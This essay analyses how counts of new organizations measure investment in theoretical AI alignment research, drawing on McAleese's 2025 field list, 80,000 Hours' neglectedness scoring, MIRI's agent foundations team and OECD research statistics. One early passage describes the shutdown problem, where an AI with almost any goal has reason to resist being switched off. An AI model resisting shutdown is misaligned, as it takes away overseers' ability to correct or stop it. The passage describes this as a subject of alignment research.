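# Why counting organizations can understate investment in theoretical alignment research

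## Alignment theory, neglect, and the inference from few new organizations

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Much of it concerns future systems more capable than their makers, which might pursue a badly specified goal in ways that nobody wanted or could stop. *Our priority research areas*, a guide by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for researchers seeking grants, sets out two challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt them.

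The institute arranges the disciplines that can help with alignment roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. At the empirical end, researchers run experiments on current models. Theoretical alignment research relies instead on mathematics, formal models or conceptual analysis. Few of the organizations founded between 2023 and 2025 work on theory. Whether this means the field neglects theory depends on what theorists do, what neglect means, and how closely the number of new organizations tracks the work and money that go into a subject.

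### What theorists work on

A theorist might try to prove that two AI systems debating in front of a judge will end up giving honest answers. Another might build a mathematical model of an agent that pursues a goal and still accepts shutdown. A third might look for a theory of how learning systems form concepts, to tell whether a machine's concept of harm matches a person's.

Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, pursues what its founders call asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if quantities such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards, but not for neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI systems. The founders want to prove a guarantee from assumptions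 about the training process, then bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as possible. They do not aim to prove one for neural networks. In the debate example, a correct proof may still not make practical training safe, because there may be a safe equilibrium, a state in which neither debater gains by changing strategy, that training never reaches. The founders hope to use learning theory and game theory to find out which equilibria training does reach.

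The shutdown example belongs to agent foundations, the part of alignment theory that formalizes agency, goals, decision-making and abstraction. A system with almost any goal has some reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal afterwards. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair says he spends his working days in this area reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He sees no use for experiments because the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, building one to study would be too dangerous, and current models do not display the phenomenon. He cites Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 and, Altair supposes, did not need experiments to resolve any difficulties. In a long reply under the essay, a commenter objects that humans and present-day models are both available as test cases, and that without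 tests nobody can know whether the mathematics describes anything real. This disagreement directly affects how much money theory deserves.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People who want to choose among the world's problems often compare them by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* puts the informal version simply: a problem is more promising the more important, solvable and neglected it is. A quantitative version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice charity, and it credits the scheme to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", and defines the three factors so that their product is the good that one more person or dollar does:

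good done per extra unit = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra unit)

The last factor is neglectedness. If R people work on a problem, one more person increases the workforce by 1/R. If a list shows 50 people when 500 work on the problem, a newcomer appears to add 2% instead of 0.2%, and the estimate of the good done is ten times too high. On 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale, a factor of ten equals two points, half of the four-point gap at which the charity becomes reasonably confident that one problem is the better choice.

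80,000 Hours partly corrects for uncounted work through its solvability estimates. It usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by groups that consciously aim at the problem. If a lot of useful work goes uncounted, doubling the counted part will solve less of the problem, so the solvability estimate should be lower. But this correction works only if whoever estimates solvability knows that the uncounted work exists.

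The charity's scoring table measures existing effort by annual spending, full-time staff and active supporters, and has no column for organizations. A problem with $10 million a year or 100 full-time staff gets 8 points for neglectedness, and one with $100 million or 1,000 staff gets 6.

This arithmetic treats neglectedness as a level of resources, but most people who call a problem neglected mean that it receives fewer resources than its importance and tractability would justify. Neither the level by itself nor theory's share of some larger total can show that. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which charts events in the field's history, shows activity shifting from agent foundations and other early subjects towards evaluations, AI control and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Theory could have gained researchers every year during such a shift, as long as the other subjects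 gained them faster. The share also depends on the total chosen, since almost any nonprofit field looks tiny beside the leading AI companies. A donor needs to know how much good another year of work or another million dollars would do.

### Organizations, people and money

In a count of this kind, an organization is a named body on a list of the field. The count may cover all active bodies or only those founded in a given period. Orthogonal, a European nonprofit that its founders announced as an agent foundations organization, clearly qualifies. In other cases, the answer depends on the label. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a survey of research agendas, has an entry called "Altair agent foundations". In a comment on the survey, the researcher behind that entry mentioned now calling the work "Dovetail research", a name that did not yet appear anywhere in public. A reader would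 probably take the old label for one person's project and the new one for an organization, though the amount of work is the same.

Counting researcher-hours, the time people spend working in a field, avoids that difficulty. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), one person's full-time work for a year, so two people working half time make one FTE. Researchers count the same way whatever their host (the university, company, charity or fellowship programme that employs or houses them). Independent researchers, who live on grants or savings without a research employer, also count the same way.

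Funding flow is the money that funders pay to a field in a given period, which can differ greatly from the money they have announced or still hold. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution in July 2026, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the commitment "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Neither figure is a year's spending. Resolution will also regrant a small part of the base to other researchers, so adding its income to theirs would count that money twice.

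It also matters whether a number describes a stock, such as the people who work on theory today, or a flow, such as the organizations founded this year. Resolution's launch added one to the new organizations of 2026, but its founding team was already working on alignment, at UK AISI's Alignment Team and at Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that within a couple of months Resolution had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff. The merger returned the number of active organizations to what it was before the launch, while the stock of researchers grew only by those who came from outside the field. Conversely, a theorist who joins an existing group adds to the stock without adding to the year's new organizations, and Resolution's founders mention that two such groups, the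 Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Simplex, are scaling up.

### From few new organizations to neglect

In these terms, the inference runs as follows:

1. Few of the organizations founded in 2023–2025 work on alignment theory.
2. The number of new organizations in a field tracks the investment in it.
3. So alignment theory receives little investment.
4. Little investment relative to importance is neglect.

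Nobody seems to have published the whole argument about alignment theory, which is usually implicit, but several texts come close. The closest is perhaps *PSA*, a forum post published the day after Resolution's launch, whose title claims that "almost nobody" works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. *PSA* lists ARC, probably the new nonprofit, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered people at universities or working independently as those who do. It doesn't argue from the founding of organizations, and it explicitly declines to call the situation bad. One commenter put the number at "a few hundred people", but used a wider definition that includes a lot of experimental work on current models.

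Resolution's founders wrote that "no large theory organizations exist", a claim about size, and offered it as a reason for theorists to join them. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) described the new nonprofit's plans as "under-resourced research bets" but gave no count to support the phrase. *Mapping AI safety orgs to threat models* proposes a method based on something like the inference. It would inform funding by matching lists of organizations to the ways AI could fail and seeing "where gaps remain". Coefficient Giving's call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, mentions "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", but not theory in particular.

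The plainest example comes from research on ageing. An 80,000 Hours article calls ageing highly neglected because "only a tiny number of research institutes" try to prevent its causes. But it attributes most of the progress against ageing to biomedical research in general, which a count of those institutes does not measure.

The scarcity of new theory organizations is the easiest of the four steps to check against a list, but the answer depends on which years are counted and how the subject is defined. A count for 2023–2025 may already be out of date. Resolution has since been joined by RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai want to do for AI safety what precise definitions of security did for encryption. 80,000 Hours also warns that narrowly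 defined problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones. Agent foundations is a much smaller subject than alignment theory defined to include complexity theory, learning theory and game theory, so it would be a mistake to compare the importance of alignment theory as a whole with the resources devoted to agent foundations alone.

The inference depends mostly on the claim that new organizations track investment. *There should be more AI safety orgs* gave this claim some support in 2023, arguing that many people with a solid machine-learning background would join an organization but would not risk independent research. If so, a shortage of organizations also means a shortage of researchers. But money can also reach theorists where they already work. In May 2025, during the period in question, Coefficient Giving granted $1.65 million to the University of Texas at Austin for work on AI safety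 and computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, according to Longterm Wiki's *Research on AI Safety and Computational Complexity Theory* (2026). A count of new organizations misses this grant because the university already existed. It also misses many awards from the Alignment Project, UK AISI's £30 million grant programme, which typically pays £50,000 to £1 million per project, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* records a smaller case, $75,000 for a contest on the shutdown problem, which people could enter without founding an organization.

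How much investment alignment theory receives depends on which work counts. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that AI safety is less neglected once academic research is included. A commenter who accepted part of this replied that it would be odd to deny that animal welfare is neglected because a huge academic field studies animals. The reply seems right about research that merely touches on a problem, but it doesn't apply to a professor who takes a grant to work on alignment theory and keeps the same post, since that is direct effort under 80,000 Hours' definition.

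Low investment relative to importance counts as neglect only if more investment would achieve something. 80,000 Hours treats low spending as a good sign only when other people have stayed away for bad reasons. Whether they have is disputed here, and even a perfect count of theorists would not settle it. One commenter on *PSA* thought theory was in a slump because it is hard to see how it fits the large language models that now dominate AI. Another replied that ARC means to apply its methods to those models, and that its project is more ambitious than incremental work, with a different balance of risk and reward.

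## What a count of organizations includes and leaves out

Checking how few new organizations work on alignment theory requires a list with founding dates. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) probably has the fullest public one. To measure how fast the field was growing, McAleese listed the organizations that do technical AI safety research and gave each a founding year, a category and an estimated number of FTEs. A companion list covers governance, policy and advocacy. Nobody seems to have published an update for 2026, and the figures below reflect his view of the field in September 2025.

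### How McAleese built the list

McAleese found organizations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, and then visited their websites. To estimate staff numbers, he looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each organization's publications. He told a commenter that the final number was "an intuitive guess based on this information". For the big AI companies, he used research agendas and publications, and tried to count only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He estimated 30 FTEs at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic.

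McAleese counted 70 technical organizations with 629 FTEs, 604 of them at organizations still active in 2025, and about 500 more FTEs in non-technical work. His estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. An earlier version of the post gave 620 active technical FTEs because it listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. When a reader asked whether the two rows separated the core team from hackathon volunteers, McAleese replied that the duplication was a mistake, and Apart now has a single row with 30. (The correction should have lowered the total by 20, not 16, but the rows in the first version add up to 4 more than its stated total.) The corrected table has 69 rows, although the text still gives 70 organizations. Errors this small make little difference to a total of about 600 but would badly distort the count for a category with a dozen people.

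McAleese also fitted growth curves for 2010 to 2025. The number of technical organizations grew by 24% a year and the number of FTEs by 21%. He had no staff numbers for past years, so he assumed that every organization had always been as large as it is now. On this assumption, Google DeepMind already had 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started. If ARC hired two theorists in 2025, the method would add them to every year since 2021, when ARC began. The FTE curve therefore changes only when an organization opens or closes. It was bound to resemble the curve for organizations, so the similarity doesn't support the premise that the number of organizations tracks investment.

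One reader who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI then, while McAleese's chart showed about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and attributed this to his assumption that each organization's size had stayed constant. His 2022 post had instead assumed that each organization started with one person and grew linearly. He thought this might be more realistic, though it would be inaccurate for organizations that grow fast and then level off. Neither assumption is based on evidence about when people joined.

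### Theory in the table

Thirty of the technical entries have founding years from 2023 to 2025, and together they have 243 FTEs. Sorted by the category McAleese gave them, they look like this:

| Category | Entries from 2023–2025 | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 |
| Interpretability | 7 | 65 |
| Safety of large language models | 6 | 20 |
| Miscellaneous technical research | 2 | 20 |
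| AI security | 4 | 18 |
| Agent foundations | 1 | 1 |
| Seven other categories, one entry each | 7 | 19 |

Orthogonal is the only agent foundations entry. McAleese also has a category called "Theoretical AI safety research", but it contains no organization founded in these years. When Orthogonal's founders announced it, they said they would hire more agent foundations researchers if they could afford to. Two years later, McAleese estimated that it had one FTE. By contrast, METR (31 FTEs), Apollo Research (19) and UK AISI (50), which test what AI systems can do and how they behave, account for two fifths of the people in the whole group.

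Older theory organizations are also scarce. ARC has 4 FTEs. Dovetail, which grew out of Alex Altair's project, has 5, and CORAL, which studies the mathematics of learning agents, has 2. Including Orthogonal, the active organizations labeled as theory have 12 FTEs, or 2% of the total for active technical organizations. So the first premise of the inference holds for this list.

It is less clear that the founding of theory organizations has slowed. Of the 39 entries from before 2023, four have a theory label, including one that McAleese marks as closed. At that rate, 30 new organizations would include about three theory organizations, but one or none would still occur by chance about one time in six. The data for 2025 are also incomplete. When a reader pointed out that the curves flattened that year, McAleese replied that it was only September and that the rest of the year's organizations were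 still to come.

The count also depends heavily on labels, because each organization gets only one, even if it does several kinds of work. Timaeus (8 FTEs) is labeled interpretability, but Clark calls it an "alignment theory startup". Simplex (2 FTEs) is also labeled interpretability, although Resolution's founders mention it alongside ARC. ACS (5 FTEs), which studies alignment in systems of many interacting agents, is labeled "Interdisciplinary". All three started in 2023 or 2024. If they count as theory, the number of new theory organizations rises from one to four, and their combined FTEs rise from 1 to 16.

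That is probably too generous, since Timaeus and Simplex also run experiments on neural networks, and outsiders can't tell how much of their time goes to mathematics. But the choice affects a count of new organizations much more than an estimate of the field's size. It quadruples the number of new organizations, while raising the active total for theory from 12 FTEs to 27, which would lower theory's neglectedness by about 0.7 points on 80,000 Hours' scale. Even then, theory has less than 5% of the technical FTEs on the list.

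Large organizations have the same problem, but relabelling can't solve it. UK AISI has a single technical row, under evaluations, with 50 FTEs, yet some of Resolution's founders came from its Alignment Team. Moving the whole institute to theory would be absurd, but leaving it under evaluations means that none of its theorists are counted as working on theory.

### What gets a row

Many of the rows stand for organizations such as charities and companies, with a name, a budget and staff, but others are there because a particular professor works on safety. Twelve of the active technical rows are the research groups of individual academics, including Jacob Steinhardt, David Krueger, Dawn Song and Max Tegmark, and these groups have 95 FTEs in total. Most of the people in such a group are usually doctoral students, and the university employs them. If McAleese had listed universities instead, or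 only separate legal entities, he would have counted fewer organizations but the same number of researchers.

The founding year of a professor's group might be the year the professor got the job or the year the group turned to safety. A professor who has been in post since 2010 and takes up alignment theory in 2024 could be listed as an old organization or a new one, or be left out. Only one of the twelve groups, Shi Feng's at George Washington University, has a founding year between 2023 and 2025. None of the twelve has a theory label, though Vincent Conitzer, whose 8 FTEs are under "Multi-agent alignment", is a game theorist.

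Two rows belong to individuals, each listed as one FTE: Steven Byrnes, who works on how to make an AI with a brain-like design safe, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Giving individuals their own rows is a sensible way to count researchers, but it is hard to do consistently, because there is no natural point at which a person working alone becomes visible enough to be included. It also means that Orthogonal, the one new theory organization of the period, counts the same as Byrnes on this list.

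Dovetail's founding date poses the biggest problem for the claim that only one theory organization is new. McAleese dates the organization to 2022, but its name had not yet appeared in public when Altair commented on the Shallow Review for 2024. The 2022 date may well be right if founding means the start of the work. But if it means the appearance of an organization with that name, Dovetail belongs in the later period, and the theory-labelled newcomers have 6 FTEs instead of 1. Also including Timaeus, Simplex and ACS would bring the total to five organizations and 21 FTEs, nearly 9% of the people in the group.

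Some rows are for organizations that mainly support other people's research. MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, has 20 FTEs, and Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which both provide office space, have 18 and 10. McAleese does not explain whether these figures count the organizations' own employees or the researchers they host. If they are employees, some presumably run programmes and buildings. If they are researchers, some may also be counted under the organization that pays them. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, has one FTE under "Provably safe AI", a label that arguably belongs to theory, and this figure leaves out the people ARIA pays elsewhere.

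Six organizations are on both the technical and the non-technical list, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and UK AISI. The other three are Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety, and an organization that McAleese records as closed on one list and newly founded on the other. This overlap doesn't distort the FTE total as long as McAleese divided the staff correctly, but anyone who adds the two lists to count organizations will count those six twice.

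### MIRI's closed row

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has the earliest founding year on the technical list, 2000. McAleese puts it under agent foundations with 10 FTEs and gives 2024 as its year of closure. MIRI also appears on the non-technical list, labeled "advocacy", with 5 FTEs and a founding year of 2024. MIRI stayed open throughout and changed what it worked on, but its two entries look like one organization closing and another opening in the same year.

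MIRI had changed direction before. According to its 2024 strategy update, its founders first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they believed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Around 2003 they gave this up and turned to alignment. Agent foundations became the main focus in 2013, and new research directions that involved more engineering replaced it in 2017. By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders thought this newer effort had largely failed. MIRI continued to support both programmes on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. The Agent Foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI didn't try to enlarge it. In 2023 MIRI decided to concentrate on persuading governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and on explaining to the public why a halt was needed.

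In a footnote to the update, a colleague called Lisa (evidently Lisa Thiergart, who managed the research programme) disagreed, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She suggested using MIRI's experience with agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that could support regulation.

A few months later, in June, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue its work as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had grown steadily more pessimistic about whether such work could yield significant results in the time available. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, as well as fiscal sponsorship, under which the team would have been independent but received restricted funds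 through MIRI. They decided that it was best to part ways.

So MIRI stopped employing one team in 2024, but its technical work as a whole did not end. A few months earlier, Stewart (2024) had announced in *April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI was hiring for a new research team on technical AI governance. In December, MIRI (2024) stated that it still supported some alignment research, which it had begun to scale back in late 2020 and 2021. Duleba, who used to manage MIRI's communications, went further after leaving, writing in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that MIRI had never stopped doing technical alignment research, though it was now a much smaller part of the whole. None of these statements gives the number of people still doing that research, so we can't say what should replace the closing date in MIRI's technical row, though zero seems wrong.

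MIRI's yearly expenses from 2019 to 2023 ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, the year its theorists left, and $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. Using MIRI's budget to measure investment in agent foundations would therefore not have shown the collapse.

The theorists kept working, but under worse conditions. In August 2024, Abram Demski, a former member of the team, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him that he should keep doing roughly what he had been doing. He mainly studies when an agent that can modify itself, or build a successor, will preserve properties that matter for safety. The successor may be too intelligent to predict in detail, so the agent has to trust it on general principles.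 In the meantime, he opened a page on Patreon, where supporters pay creators directly. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of subscribers at the highest level then on offer to earn a salary.

In a comment on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), someone advising the researchers described plans for an umbrella organization that would host them individually, since they had not settled on a shared agenda or a leader. Such an organization, AFFINE (Agent Foundations Field Network), was formed and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received only relatively small amounts, and according to a later comment in the same thread, the researchers would probably keep applying for funding individually.

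A year later, McAleese's list has no row for AFFINE, Garrabrant or Demski. Removing MIRI took 10 of the 22 FTEs with a theory label off the active total, and nothing replaced them. Byrnes, an independent theorist, does get a row, so the omission doesn't follow from any rule about what an organization is. Putting all 10 back would also be wrong, because the 10 was a guess and some of the loss was real. Demski writes that dealing with MIRI's decision, and later applying for grants and jobs, had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year. An accurate count of researcher-hours would have shown a dip in 2024, though nobody has measured its size, whereas the list shows a fall of almost half.

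Two years later, some of them were colleagues again. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen lists the members as Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and himself, and says the team will continue in the spirit of MIRI's. Their first projects concern the nature of concepts, trust between agents, and better foundations for game theory. They plan to recruit experienced researchers soon and junior ones later. Gillen thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he ranks efforts to delay superintelligence above most technical research. A similar judgement led MIRI to let its team go.

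A list for 2026 would record hardly any of this. The five theorists would add no organization because they are a team within Resolution, and the row for MIRI's technical work would still be marked closed. Timaeus would presumably get a closing date too, because it merged into Resolution. That would make it look as if one of the few organizations of 2023–2025 that could claim to do theory had shut down.

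### People who work on safety elsewhere

The most thorough critic of McAleese's figures was Ben, a commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Ben argued that the post counts people at AI safety organizations, which significantly understates how many people work on AI safety because many of them belong to organizations that don't call themselves AI safety organizations. He could vouch for this in academic technical research, his own area, and expected it to be true elsewhere. He accepted that some employees of safety organizations do other things, which makes the count too high, but he thought this was the smaller error.

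Ben also questioned the numbers for organizations on the list. McAleese gives CHAI 10 FTEs, but Ben estimated 18 technical FTEs, after allowing for people on CHAI's website who do not work on safety. He noticed that the list left out many Chinese groups, including some that call themselves AI safety groups.

McAleese agreed that he was counting people at AI safety organizations as a proxy for the size of the field. As an example of someone he would miss, he described a researcher who works on language models in general and divides the week between new alignment methods and ordinary benchmarks. He said he might add an "other" category. Ben replied that he was also thinking of researchers who are more or less completely focused on safety but don't brand themselves that way or belong to a safety organization. Each of these researchers would add a whole FTE to the count, while the one in McAleese's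 example would add only a fraction.

Where outside figures exist for a technical row, they tend to be higher than McAleese's. He estimated that Google DeepMind's safety team had 30 people, but one commenter believed it had more than 40. In August 2025, ARC's team page listed five full-time researchers, one more than his estimate, and four research collaborators, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In one clear case on the non-technical list, the outside figure was lower. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on the risks in question, because the centre also covers AI ethics and the humanities. McAleese conceded that he might have overestimated in such cases.

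Another commenter used changes in McAleese's estimates to work out the total undercount. In 2022 McAleese had put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, but by 2025 he put the number for that same year above 100. The commenter reasoned that if each update added people who had already been in the field for years, the current estimate must also be missing people. The true number might then be 50% to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 active technical FTEs. This argument is too strong because, as McAleese explained, only part of the increase came from organizations he had added. Part came from his decision to give every organization its present size from the year it was founded, which raises the 2016 figure without identifying any researchers he had missed.

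If theory were undercounted at the commenter's highest rate, its 12 labelled FTEs would become 24. The rate for theory need not match the rate for the whole field, and it may be higher, since the MIRI researchers were no longer listed even though they continued their work.

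## When counting organizations understates a field

Doubling theory's FTEs would lower its neglectedness score on 80,000 Hours' scale by 0.6 points. But the commenter's argument applied to the whole field, and if every category doubles, theory's share is still 2%.

A count of organizations can therefore be wrong about a field's level, meaning the amount of work people do in it, and still be right about the field's share of a larger total. A donor who uses 80,000 Hours' formula needs the level, while a complaint that evaluations have crowded out theory is about the share. Work outside the counted organizations always adds to the level, but its effect on the share depends on how much uncounted work there is in other fields.

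### Level and share

Suppose a list contains N bodies in a field, with m FTEs each on average. Let X be all the other FTEs that people put into the subject, for example in university posts, in teams within larger institutions, on individual grants or in their spare time. The field's total labour is

H = N·m + X

Multiplying the number of counted organizations, N, by their average headcount, m, gives an estimate of the field's total headcount, H. This estimate is too low by exactly X, the number of people who work outside those organizations.

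Most readers of a list know N but not m, so they can also err in the opposite direction and overestimate a field. The 66 active technical organizations on McAleese's list average about nine FTEs each. A reader who sees four theory organizations and assumes they are of average size will estimate 36 FTEs, when the four have 12. That estimate is too high for theory as a whole unless at least 24 FTEs work on it elsewhere.

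For the share, we also need the totals for all the fields on the list. Call the total labour H_all, including work outside the counted bodies, and the total number of bodies N_all. The count understates a field's share exactly when

N / N_all < H / H_all

Multiplying both sides by H_all and dividing by N gives

H_all / N_all < H / N

The right-hand side equals m + X/N, the field's labour per counted organization, including outside work. The count therefore understates a field's share only if the field has more labour per counted organization than all fields combined. A large X isn't enough by itself. If theory has 50 people outside its organizations but other fields have even more labour per counted organization, the count overstates theory's share.

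When N is zero, we can't divide by it, and the count becomes useless. All the labour is then outside, so H = X, while the count puts both the level and the share at zero. Any outside work makes these figures too low, but we can't tell from the count by how much. The count is the same for a subject that nobody studies as for one that thousands of professors study. *The prestige and status of research fields within mathematics* (2020) calls mathematics a large field because of the number of active mathematicians, and cites an estimate of 25,632 with faculty positions in the United States in 2017, about 3% of all American faculty. A list of independent mathematics institutes founded that year could have been empty even with that many mathematicians on faculties.

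Alignment theory comes close to this case. With the same amount of work being done, N for 2023–2025 would have been zero if Orthogonal's founders had started a few months earlier, or two if McAleese had dated Dovetail to 2024.

### Theory compared with evaluations

The recount of McAleese's list has one new theory organization, with 1 FTE, and three new evaluations organizations, with 100 FTEs in total. Theory has 25% of these four organizations but only about 1% of their 101 FTEs. If nobody worked on either subject anywhere else, counting organizations would make theory's share of FTEs look about 25 times too large.

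Now suppose that X FTEs work on theory outside its one new body, and that evaluations have no outside labour. Theory's true share is (1 + X)/(101 + X), which equals one quarter when

4(1 + X) = 101 + X

and so X = 97/3, or about 32. With fewer than 32 outside FTEs in theory, the count overstates its share, and with more it understates it. The condition on labour per body leads to the same number. Evaluations have 33.3 FTEs per body, so theory needs 33.3 for its single body, of which it already has one.

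But people also work on evaluations outside those three organizations. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, invited proposals for new benchmarks in November 2023. The British and American government institutes later used some of the resulting benchmarks, including LAB-Bench and Cybench, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release. If Y is the number of outside FTEs in evaluations, the requirement for theory becomes X = (97 + Y)/3:

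| Outside FTEs in evaluations | Outside FTEs theory needs for a 25% share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 30 | 42 |
| 100 | 66 |
| 200 | 99 |

The count already puts evaluations three times as high as theory. For every three additional people found in evaluations, one additional person in theory is therefore enough to keep the ratio the same.

Eleven of the 32 are FTEs at ARC, Dovetail and CORAL, which this count excludes because it covers only organizations founded in 2023–2025, while McAleese's list labels no organization founded before 2023 as evaluations. Adding the 11 raises theory's share of the labour from 1% to 11%. The other 21 would have to be people whom the list omits or puts under another label.

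The number of missing theorists needed depends on whether McAleese counted them in another category or left them out. A theorist at UK AISI who was counted under evaluations adds one FTE to theory and subtracts one from evaluations. If all the missing theorists had been counted under evaluations, the total would stay at 101, and about 24 of them would be enough instead of 32. A professor missing from the list adds to theory without reducing evaluations.

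A broader definition of theory makes it harder to argue that the count understates theory's share. If Timaeus, Simplex and ACS count as theory, it has four of the seven bodies in the comparison, or 57%. For its share of the labour to match, it would need another 117 FTEs on top of the 16 inside those four bodies. Each small organization that moves into theory raises theory's share of the bodies much more than its share of the labour. A broader definition also brings in more people outside the counted organizations, but there would have to be many of them to offset this.

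Evaluations are an extreme comparison, since UK AISI alone has half the FTEs in that field. Comparing theory with all active technical organizations, whatever their age, is more representative. Theory has four of the 66 organizations (6%) but only 2% of their FTEs. The other 62 average about 9.5 FTEs each. To match that average, theory would need 38 FTEs for its four organizations, so 26 would have to work outside them. The count therefore understates theory's share only if more than two thirds of theory work happens outside theory organizations, assuming no other subject has outside work. If half the work in other subjects also happens outside the listed organizations, the threshold for theory rises to 84%.

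Counting organizations overstates investment in theory because theory organizations are small, but understates it because theoretical work also happens outside them. Only evidence about how many people work outside them can show which effect is larger, and a difference of 20 or 30 people could change the answer. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) typically gives a theoretical research agenda 1 to 10 FTEs, a range too wide to settle the question.

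### How statisticians measure research

Government statisticians have faced the same problem for much longer. In 1963 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) met national experts in Frascati, Italy, to agree on how countries should survey their research. The main measures in the seventh edition of their guidelines, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), are spending on research and development and the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) who carry it out. Organizations matter mostly because they answer the surveys.

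The manual explains that research is rare and that a fairly small number of institutions do much of it. It therefore advises statisticians to survey every large performer and only a sample of the smaller ones. This advice implies that the number of institutions is a poor guide to the amount of research, since otherwise it would hardly matter which ones they surveyed. McAleese's list is also uneven, with organizations of 1 and 50 FTEs each taking up one row.

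The OECD also distinguishes an institution's research staff from its employees. The research staff include outsiders who contribute to its projects, and may consist entirely of outsiders. An association with no identity separate from its members doesn't count as an institution, and statisticians should attribute its research to each member according to what that member contributed. A loose network of theorists would therefore add nothing to the number of institutions, but the work its members did at their universities would still appear in the statistics. University staff divide their time between research and teaching. If no better data exist, the manual recommends surveying how they spend their working hours, preferably by asking the researchers themselves rather than the administration.

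Even so, the official method starts from institutions and misses some of the people who do not belong to one. The manual excludes people who pursue their own interests as researchers or inventors in their own time, and it does not recommend surveying households. Doctoral students who conduct only independent research are not counted as staff, although an outside grant to one of them may be counted as spending. A theorist who lives on savings would presumably be missing from both national statistics and McAleese's list.

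Economists have tried to measure this missing work in one area, the development of consumer products. *Comparing Business and Household Sector Innovation in Consumer Products* describes a survey of 1,173 British adults, 6.1% of whom had created or modified a product for their own use in the previous three years. That corresponds to nearly 2.9 million people. Each year they spent more than 1.4 times as much on this as all British firms spent on research and development for consumer products, so counting only firms' spending would miss more than half of the total.

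Similar surveys elsewhere found that consumers spent much less relative to firms: 33% as much in the United States and 13% in Japan, according to MIT News. Counting only firms' spending therefore understates the total in all three countries, but by very different amounts, which distorts comparisons between them. If British and Japanese firms spent the same amount, the British total would be more than twice the Japanese one once consumers were included. Estimates for a single country also vary. Sichel and von Hippel, in *Household Innovation, R&D, and New Measures of Intangible Capital*, put American households' investment in 2017 at $41 billion in 2012 dollars, about half of what producers spent on developing new products for consumers. That share is well above 33%, though the two estimates differ in both method and year.

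People who adapt products in their leisure time have little in common with alignment theorists, so it would be a mistake to apply one group's ratio to the other. But the ratios help show how demanding the condition on theory's share is. Even at the British rate, the 12 FTEs in theory organizations would have about 17 more outside them, fewer than the 26 needed to justify theory's 6% share of the active organizations. Those 17 would still more than double the number of FTEs in theory.

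### Why theory might need few organizations

There are reasons to expect a large X in theoretical research: theorists need little equipment and few staff, have no product to sell, and can build a career on work published under their own names. These reasons explain why a given amount of theory might produce fewer organizations than the same amount of experimental work. They don't show that the amount of theory is large, since they would apply equally to a field with hardly any organizations or people.

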